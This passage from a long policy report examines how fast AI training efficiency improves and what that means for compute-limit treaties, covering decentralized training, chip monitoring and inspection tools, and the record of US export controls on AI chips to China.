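The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Ho attributes such noise to the small number of models behind each line, at most eight. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on tests, and took about a tenth of the computation, which corresponds to roughly 40-fold a year. Taking other studies into account as well, Scher estimated 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

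Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models known for using a great deal of computation, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving Scher's result. When Scher removed both, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average was 44-fold. Shah withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable because its results were so spread out. He agreed with Scher that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress. Asked how much less computation would be needed to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release, Scher predicted 20-fold less and Shah about 13-fold less.

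### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the computation needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Reaching a capability for the first time is a different problem, because developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable and may know how the leader achieved it. They can also train their own model on the outputs of the leader's model.

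In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so distillation looks like a gain in efficiency even though someone also had to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher kept them because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones.

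Scher's faster rates are relevant to somebody who wants to reproduce Grok 4, because they can learn from existing models, which most proposals leave in use. The slower rates are probably a better guide for a model far beyond any existing one, since its developer would have no model of that quality to learn from. A ban that begins before anyone has built a dangerous model should therefore last longer than one that begins afterwards. Scher mentions, however, that if extra computation brings diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method there may be equivalent to an enormous amount of extra computation.

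The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to tasks that require using tools. Hardly anyone trained models to do this in 2023, so older models look weak and progress looks fast. Newer models may also have been trained specifically for the tests, or on data that contains the answers. Scher also used each reasoning model's score at its highest setting, so part of the apparent reduction in training computation came from letting newer models compute for longer when they answer.

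Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). According to Epoch AI's review, Millidge's evidence includes the move from raw web pages to carefully filtered and artificially generated text, and the large sums that laboratories pay data suppliers. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han separated the effect of improvements in model design since GPT-2 from that of improvements in public training data since 2019. Data accounted for most of the gain, but they consider it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less.

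If they are right, a ban on research into training algorithms would miss much of the problem unless it also covered work on data. A good dataset is easy to copy, so the owner of a small cluster could benefit from it soon after publication.

Two other estimates are near the low end. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a gain of about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

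| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, excluding distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks | 3.5× | 2–40× |
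| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | Not given |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, in the last row, would imply a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are, and thinks better data explains part of the gain. The rest may depend on the size of the training runs.

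### Whether small clusters benefit as much

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small networks, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the network then needed. Together, the improvements they tested produced a gain of less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for the improvements they had not tested brought the total to only about 76-fold.

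Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing networks of different sizes. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the older design it replaced, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated a 77-fold saving for the training runs of 2017 and a 352-fold saving for runs of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which they took as typical of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data cut the computation needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the gain that the researchers could explain.

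If later inventions work the same way, each will help a large laboratory more than the owner of a small cluster. Each new method would also save less as the computation needed to reproduce a forbidden run fell, so further reductions would come more slowly. Limits on training and cluster size would then last longer than if algorithms improved at a constant yearly rate. For runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have cut the computation needed only 20-fold over a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year, which is less than chips improved over the same period.

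But a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in about 25 seconds. The 16 H100s allowed under MIRI's draft can perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, well above the scale at which the transformer's advantage reached 352-fold. Scale dependence therefore protects a treaty much less than it might seem to, because the owner of those chips would miss only the inventions whose benefits appear mainly in even larger runs.

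The estimate for 2023 also extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, which used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP according to Epoch AI. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, and they left out post-training. Ho points out that models improved considerably in the year before the review although training runs hardly grew, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

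Even so, their results show a problem with using any past rate to predict what happens under a ban, because part of the historical gain came from training old inventions at ever larger scale. A series of growing transformers with a recent design called mixture of experts becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant 2-fold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer. A ban that stopped training runs from growing would remove the part of the gain that depends on growth, but nobody knows how large that part is.

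Secrecy could also slow the spread of new methods. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), if the leading companies kept their algorithms and data to themselves, smaller developers would catch up more slowly, but they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field as a whole shared some progress.

### How much research depends on computing power

Barnett's count of 36 innovations suggested that researchers could have discovered about half of them with very modest hardware. Economic models give computing power a larger role, because they also consider the number of experiments that researchers can run. Whitfill and colleagues describe the growth of algorithmic efficiency with this equation:

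dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> · E<sup>λ</sup>

A is efficiency and E is the computation spent on experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In this model, efficiency can keep growing exponentially only if E does too.

They applied the model to the time horizon, the research group METR's measure of the longest tasks an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power OpenAI used for research also grew exponentially. The model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of the time horizon.

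Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projections, in which the company's computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Both dates may be too late, since Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. A faster trend would not change the proportional effect of a slowdown, however.

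A supply ban would slow growth far more than OpenAI's projections do. Once laboratories had pooled all the chips they could, E would be roughly constant, and the equation then gives

A(t) = (1 + β·r·t)<sup>1/β</sup>

where r is the growth rate when E stops growing and t is the number of years since. Suppose that efficiency had been tripling every year, so that r is ln(3), or 1.1. If it kept tripling, it would rise 59,000-fold in ten years. With β at 1 it would rise only 12-fold, and with β at 0.2 about 330-fold. The earlier assumption that efficiency keeps tripling under a supply ban may therefore be much too pessimistic. Estimates of how research pays off are too uncertain to say which value of β is closest, and a laboratory could also move chips from customer services to experiments, which would keep E growing for some time.

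The model's main assumption is that only computing power limits research. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly for simplicity, and it rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a milder effect, in which limits on computing power slow growth in the time horizon somewhat but companies partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

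Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI systems could keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers only if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since companies introduced coding agents is 9 per cent, but it has been rising. If it reaches 15 per cent, a supply ban would slow research much less, because existing chips would be enough to run the AI researchers.

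### Using inference in place of training

Without further training, a developer can let a model reason for longer, have it produce many answers and use software to pick the best, or connect it to tools and a memory so that it works through a long task in steps.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the revoked American one of 10<sup>26</sup> both count training and ignore inference. As an illustration, without data, Ansari writes that a capability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers directly may take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses heavy inference. The closest measurement in Epoch AI's review shows a smaller gain. On science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models performed about as well as ordinary models with 10 times their training computation. That gain came partly from extra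 training in how to reason, and the models cost much more to run.

Even a 10-fold substitution would weaken a training cap considerably, because a legal model under MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could perform like one trained with 10<sup>25</sup>. The cap would also not limit how much computation the owner of a declared data centre spends on a single problem. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a day, more than three times the treaty's limit for training a model. Sixteen H100s would need about 17 years for the same work, so this loophole mainly benefits owners of large data centres, whom inspectors can find.

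Developers can also use inference to generate synthetic text or worked solutions on a large fleet of chips, then train a better small model on them. If the cap covers only the final training run, it leaves out the computation that produced this data. A regulator could close this gap by counting data generation towards the cap, but would have to know where a developer's data came from.

Inference is also getting cheaper. Scher cites a study by Gundlach, which found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes the same study's estimate that better algorithms cut the price about 3-fold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. A use of chips that looks harmless when a treaty begins could therefore become a way around the treaty a few years later.

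Aguirre's cap on running speed addresses this directly. Regulators could also supervise inference. Of the 20 ways of doing so that Ansari rates, 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products, but Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A training cap therefore works best if it is low enough that the permitted models would not become dangerous even with very heavy inference.

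### Efficiency under a ban on research

Every estimate in the table comes from years in which companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and trained larger models. These inputs grew together, so the data cannot show how much efficiency would improve if one of them stopped growing. The data also include no period in which governments banned the research.

Scher guesses that a ban would leave 1 to 10 per cent of the present research effort, but progress might not fall in proportion. A tenth of the effort could produce more than a tenth of the progress if the remaining researchers chose the best ideas, or less if they could not test those ideas at scale or share them. *The Closing Window* uses the historical estimates to argue that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but governments cannot use the same estimates to predict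 how well such restrictions would work.

A treaty agency would still have to choose a rate to decide how quickly to lower its limits. If it assumed 3-fold a year and the real figure was 20-fold, its limit would be 44 times too high after two years. If it assumed 20-fold and research had nearly stopped, it would ban much harmless computing and lose support. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between staff, data and chips, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Governments could collect these figures before a treaty begins, while the companies still have the staff and records to produce them.

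## Tests of scattered training and of chip monitoring

When better algorithms force a treaty agency to lower its limits, inspectors have to enforce the new limits on smaller clusters. Inspectors would fail if developers could train a large model on many small clusters joined over the internet, or if nobody could tell what the chips in a declared data centre were computing. Engineers have tested this kind of scattered training on real models, but many of the tools for monitoring chips still exist only as designs.

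### How training works across separate sites

Chips must share their results before each new training step, so data centres link them with connections thousands of times faster than a home's. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second, sending a single update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

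Low-communication training reduces this traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. Every site trains its own copy of the model on its share of the data for many steps, then exchanges a summary of the changes with the other sites, and all of them continue from the average. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues showed with a method called DiLoCo that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in the model's quality. Later versions also compress the summaries and send them while the chips keep working. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which sites don't have to wait for one another, and reports results comparable to those of standard training even when hardware kept failing.

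Scattered training wastes some computation because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, moving from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the loss kept growing at that rate, training on 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computation as on one. This is a long extrapolation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates such losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

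### The largest scattered runs

Big companies and small start-ups use these methods for different reasons. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) mentions that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that a company can more easily find a few hundred megawatts of spare electricity in each of several regions than several gigawatts in one. Inspectors could find sites of that size without much trouble, so this kind of training is a problem only for rules that treat each building separately.

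Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research instead want to pool chips from many contributors over the internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on different continents. The machines worked for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for seven. Kryś and colleagues note that models trained this way do worse on tests than others of similar size. Epoch AI finds INTELLECT-1 about as capable as a model trained with a similar amount of computation, so the small amount of training probably explains most of the weakness.

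As of May 2026, the largest published run based on DiLoCo was Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion weights. Rahman reports that it matched Meta's Llama 2 70B after training on much less text, and that its chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. But it used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, and the gap to the newest models is probably wider.

Covenant-72B has seven times as many weights as INTELLECT-1 and took eight times as much computation to train. Epoch AI had estimated that known methods, combined, could in theory support a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, trained with 64 times as much computation. Developers have almost reached that size, but with only an eighth of that computation. A shortage of chips therefore seems to limit these projects more than slow connections do.

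The table compares the two runs with what larger networks could do, using Epoch AI's estimates. Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research. The last row assumes someone spent as much on AI hardware as Bitcoin's operators have spent on their mining hardware, about $30 billion.

| Run or network | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1/8,000 |
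| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,000 |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1/25 |
| Network worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 6 times |

The computation used in the largest scattered training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, scattered training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers this unlikely within the decade, because small companies would have to attract a huge number of chips. Kryś and colleagues add that Folding@home's 280,000 graphics processors did very different work, so its speed is only a rough guide to what volunteers could contribute to AI. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible,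 though it might be possible across several small data centres.

A training run can use far less computation than frontier runs do and still exceed a low limit. Running at Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days would produce 4 per cent of the computation used for Grok 4, but 20 times what MIRI's draft treaty allows for training a model. Rahman's simulation suggests that training scattered across many sites could exceed the limits in both existing laws and the draft treaty, although it extrapolates to as many as 250 times more sites than the published experiments used.

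Post-training suits scattered hardware better than pre-training does, because separate machines can each run some of the model's attempts at a task. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to post-train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, but they cannot tell whether the scattered hardware or the training method was the cause.

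### Rules for linked clusters

Low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their chips, but it does not reduce the number they need. Kryś and colleagues conclude that controls on the quantity of chips, such as export controls, remain relevant. If Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss is extended to thousands of sites, repeating Grok 4's training run in a year would take more than 16,000 clusters of 16 H100s, or about 265,000 H100s in total, rather than 2,500 clusters. A register that covered most of the world's chips would make it hard to collect that many unnoticed.

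For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments track chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. It also warns that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, such as those with 5,000 chips, because several could work on the same model.

Rahman proposes that owners register any cluster above a limit on either computing speed or memory, whereas MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based only on speed. Memory matters because each site usually has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a site with little memory can train only a small one. Developers could get around this by splitting a model across machines, as the start-up Pluralis did to train one with 8 billion weights, but splitting larger models would add to the cost and waste more computation.

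Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules also consider how fast a chip can read its memory and the speed of the connections inside a machine. They want cloud companies to check customers' identities and get better at detecting when a customer splits one job among several providers, but say this work is moving too slowly. Limits on internet speed look much less promising because, as Rahman points out, governments would have to slow household connections to far below their present speed.

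### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are doing permitted work and that nobody has undeclared ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually do both in six largely independent ways: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but a determined state could probably defeat the technical ones until they are much further developed.

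In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari graded 20 tools by readiness. A near-term tool needs engineering but no fundamental research, while a speculative one is only a concept. The grades are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret programmes may be further ahead. The table covers the tools that matter most for a treaty.

| Tool | What it verifies | What exists | Ansari's grade |
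|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Sales and customs records | Near-term |
| Power data | Whether a site uses as much electricity as a data centre | Ordinary meters | Ready for rough detection |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Suitable security features in the H100 | Near-term in software |
| Limit on links | That chips cannot join a larger cluster | No chip with a built-in limit | Speculative on the chip, near-term outside it |
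| Workload classifier | Whether a job is AI training | Tests with cooperative users | Ready if users cooperate |
| Replay of training | That a declared job produced the declared model | Early protocols | Needs research |
| Meter on the chip | How many FLOP the chip has performed | Designs without a working prototype | Needs research |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has and what its owner does with them | Long practice in arms control | Ready |

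Purchase records are more useful for identifying owners than for locating chips. Epoch AI traced most of the world's AI chips to their owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, or about 3 million. Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites, so a government with access to company records should do better. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

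Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment, which is rare on buildings of that size. A data centre with 10,000 H100s covers about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Satellites can also observe a country without its permission, whereas obtaining electricity records requires help from its power companies.

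Those records are less specific, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also be a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a university campus. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Even if that is an undercount, as its source suspects, inspectors could visit them all. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s.

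To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves its identity, so it has the same weakness against capable states that MIRI sees in current chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that checks like these can detect a violation but not stop it, so somebody still has to investigate and act.

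### Checking what the chips compute

A chip in a known building may still be used for forbidden work. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and activity inside the chip. In one set of tests, it was right 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. Users in those tests were not trying to mislead it, and Ansari found no systematic test of what happens when they do. If the software made errors equally often in both directions, it would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 permitted jobs. It also cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

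Inspectors could instead account for the chips' time. The owner would declare every job, inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust, and the owner would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation. A lower limit on training compute requires more accurate accounts. Suppose inspectors could explain 99 per cent of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s. At the speed Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's training, the unexplained 1 per cent would take about 28 years to repeat that run, but only three weeks to reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To rule out such a breach over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for about 99.94 per cent of the chips' time. The trusted computers do not exist yet, and the methods for proving how a developer trained a model are at an early stage.

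Limits on the links between chips would not require reading anybody's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another, but a connection to everything else that is only fast enough to send text to users and too slow for ordinary training. It lists this as one of the more promising options and suggests that small changes to existing technology would be enough. One proposed limit for such groups is one gigabyte per second, more than 100 times the upload speed of a typical home. Since start-ups have trained models over ordinary internet connections, the limit would have to be much lower to be useful. Ansari found no study of what speed would block frontier training but still permit legitimate scientific computing.

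The most ambitious tools would be part of the chip. One design spreads 10,000 security circuits over the chip, which together would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Each circuit counts down an allowance of computation and stops working unless a regulator renews the allowance. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and the outside world to record what the chip does. Nobody has built either design and tested it against attack. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

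Chip-monitoring tools may not have to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but it probably could not do this to thousands, and inspectors might find traces of the work. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering visible, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip in the series.

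Ansari estimates that the most important chip-based tools will take six to eight years or more, including about four for enough new chips to replace old ones. Devices that owners could attach to existing chips might arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

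### Inspectors inside laboratories

People who want the hardware first doubt that governments would let a rival see their companies' secrets. Tools that check a computation without revealing it would remove this obstacle, but they are the least mature. Baker and colleagues looked only for methods that could protect models, data and code, and concluded that states can't verify compliance with confidence until research advances significantly.

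Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments need no new technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to the data centres and could read code, messages, work logs and records of chip use, question employees, and use AI systems to search the logs. Preparation would be quick because companies already collect most of this material for their own purposes.

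Inspectors with this access could enforce rules that no chip meter could, because a meter would record only the amount of computation. They could see whether AI systems were doing AI research on their own, limit how long those systems worked without supervision, and check which skills a company was trying to improve through post-training.

Choussat and Khoja accept that the inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that inspection would change little because states can already steal these secrets by bribing employees or breaking into networks. Their argument is reasonable for the broad outlines of a company's methods, but theft is slow and incomplete, while an inspector would see everything at once. A government that secretly kept a few thousand chips could train a better model on them using what its inspectors learned.

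The choice therefore depends mainly on how much access governments will grant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* agrees with Choussat and Khoja that physical access can often replace missing technology. Nobody has tried whole-lab inspection. Its supporters point to the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Counting warheads is much easier than deciding whether one of thousands of experiments is forbidden research, though lab inspectors would have far more records to work with.

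Inspectors at known companies cannot see a laboratory that a government has hidden. To find one, Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' sales records with the declared chips, then use satellite images and electricity data. These methods work well for large sites but poorly for small ones, even if human inspectors make up for the missing hardware elsewhere.

### The cheating that present tools could miss

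Inspectors stationed at a large declared data centre could probably detect an attempt to repeat Grok 4's training run there, because it would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than three months. Detection would be harder at undeclared sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detecting clusters from outside with the computation each cluster could perform in a year at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

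| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Found | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Mostly found | May escape |
| 1,000 | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Hard to tell from other buildings | Likely to escape |
| 100 | 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No visible sign | Likely to escape |

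Informants, sales records and spies could improve these odds, but nobody outside the intelligence services knows by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

Present tools are therefore much better suited to a high limit than to a low one. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months to exceed Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and one of 10,000 would need about eight years. Even 100 hidden H100s could exceed MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Aguirre's cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within five years to keep its original margin, and 1,000 hidden H100s could then exceed it in four months.

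## What export controls and data-centre pauses have done

The United States has limited China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, and several governments have paused data-centre construction. These restrictions offer some evidence of how companies and governments respond when they want more chips than the rules allow, which engineering tests of monitoring tools cannot show.

The American export controls aim to keep the United States ahead of China, not to stop AI everywhere. *Sweeping New US Export Controls Target China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022), a guide to the first rule by the law firm Goodwin, says the goal is to "maintain as large a lead as possible". American companies may still buy all the chips they can get. The record therefore shows how well a government can enforce a limit on chips and how much the limit delays a rival, but it does not test a global ban.

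### The limits and the chips that avoided them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first limits on 7 October 2022. It scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000 on this measure, which is now called total processing performance. The table gives the main limits since then.

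| Date | What the rule covers | Main limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips for China | Score of at least 4,800, with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second | Nvidia sold chips with slower links |
| October 2023 | Chips for China and many other countries | Score of at least 4,800, or a lower score on a small chip | Nvidia sold the slower H20 |
| January 2025 | Chips for most of the world | Total score of 790 million for many countries, or about 50,000 H100s | The government never enforced it |
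| January 2026 | Case-by-case sales of the H200 and similar chips to China | Score below 21,000, and no more than half the volume sold in the United States | Beijing held back most imports |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Total score above 12 million, or about 750 H100s | In force since 19 November |

The Bureau justified the first rule on military and human rights grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its citizens. The Bureau would refuse most licence applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

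In 2022, a chip needed an export licence only if it reached the limits on both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling in China by slowing the links. Its A800 and H800 did AI arithmetic about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023.

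A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the limit on links and added one on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each scored below the threshold. Export Compliance Daily lists a second category of restricted chips, with a minimum score of 2,400 at a density of 1.6, or 1,600 at a density of 3.2. The Bureau wanted to cover chips that the first rule had missed but that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

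Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a total processing performance of 2,368 under the US export rules. It computes at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but reads its memory slightly faster, and memory speed matters more for inference than for training. The new limits therefore reduced each chip's usefulness to Chinese companies much more for training models than for serving users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also required licences for sales to many more countries. It would normally approve these sales unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. In the same document, it said the 2022 rule had come into force quickly because six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. Governments could hardly negotiate a chip treaty without giving buyers time to prepare,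 so they should expect stockpiling during the negotiations.

In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the stated aim of that month's rules was to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its domestic chip industry.

### Changes of policy in Washington and Beijing

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide system. The Biden administration published it in its last days in office. Close allies could have bought chips freely, many other countries could have bought them up to a limit, and countries such as China would have remained cut off. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

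After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, considered several replacements, including looser controls and deals with individual governments, and favoured a revised version of the country tiers. The administration did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the official statement that the rule "has never been enforced".

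Policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the sales. In July the government agreed to grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Bureau set in January. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, Chinese buyers had to screen their own users, and outside laboratories in the United States had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff. Washington eventually approved ten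 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing then restricted the sales itself. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs officers were told in January to block the H200, while Shanghai and other cities were telling state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

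By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without giving a reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before that.

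The chips in Hong Kong have about 30 per cent as much computing power as Epoch AI estimated China had at the end of 2025. Beijing gave up this immediate gain to protect demand for Chinese chips. A government willing to do that may be hard to threaten with an embargo, which is the main penalty for non-members in MIRI's draft treaty.

### Rented chips and the bills before Congress

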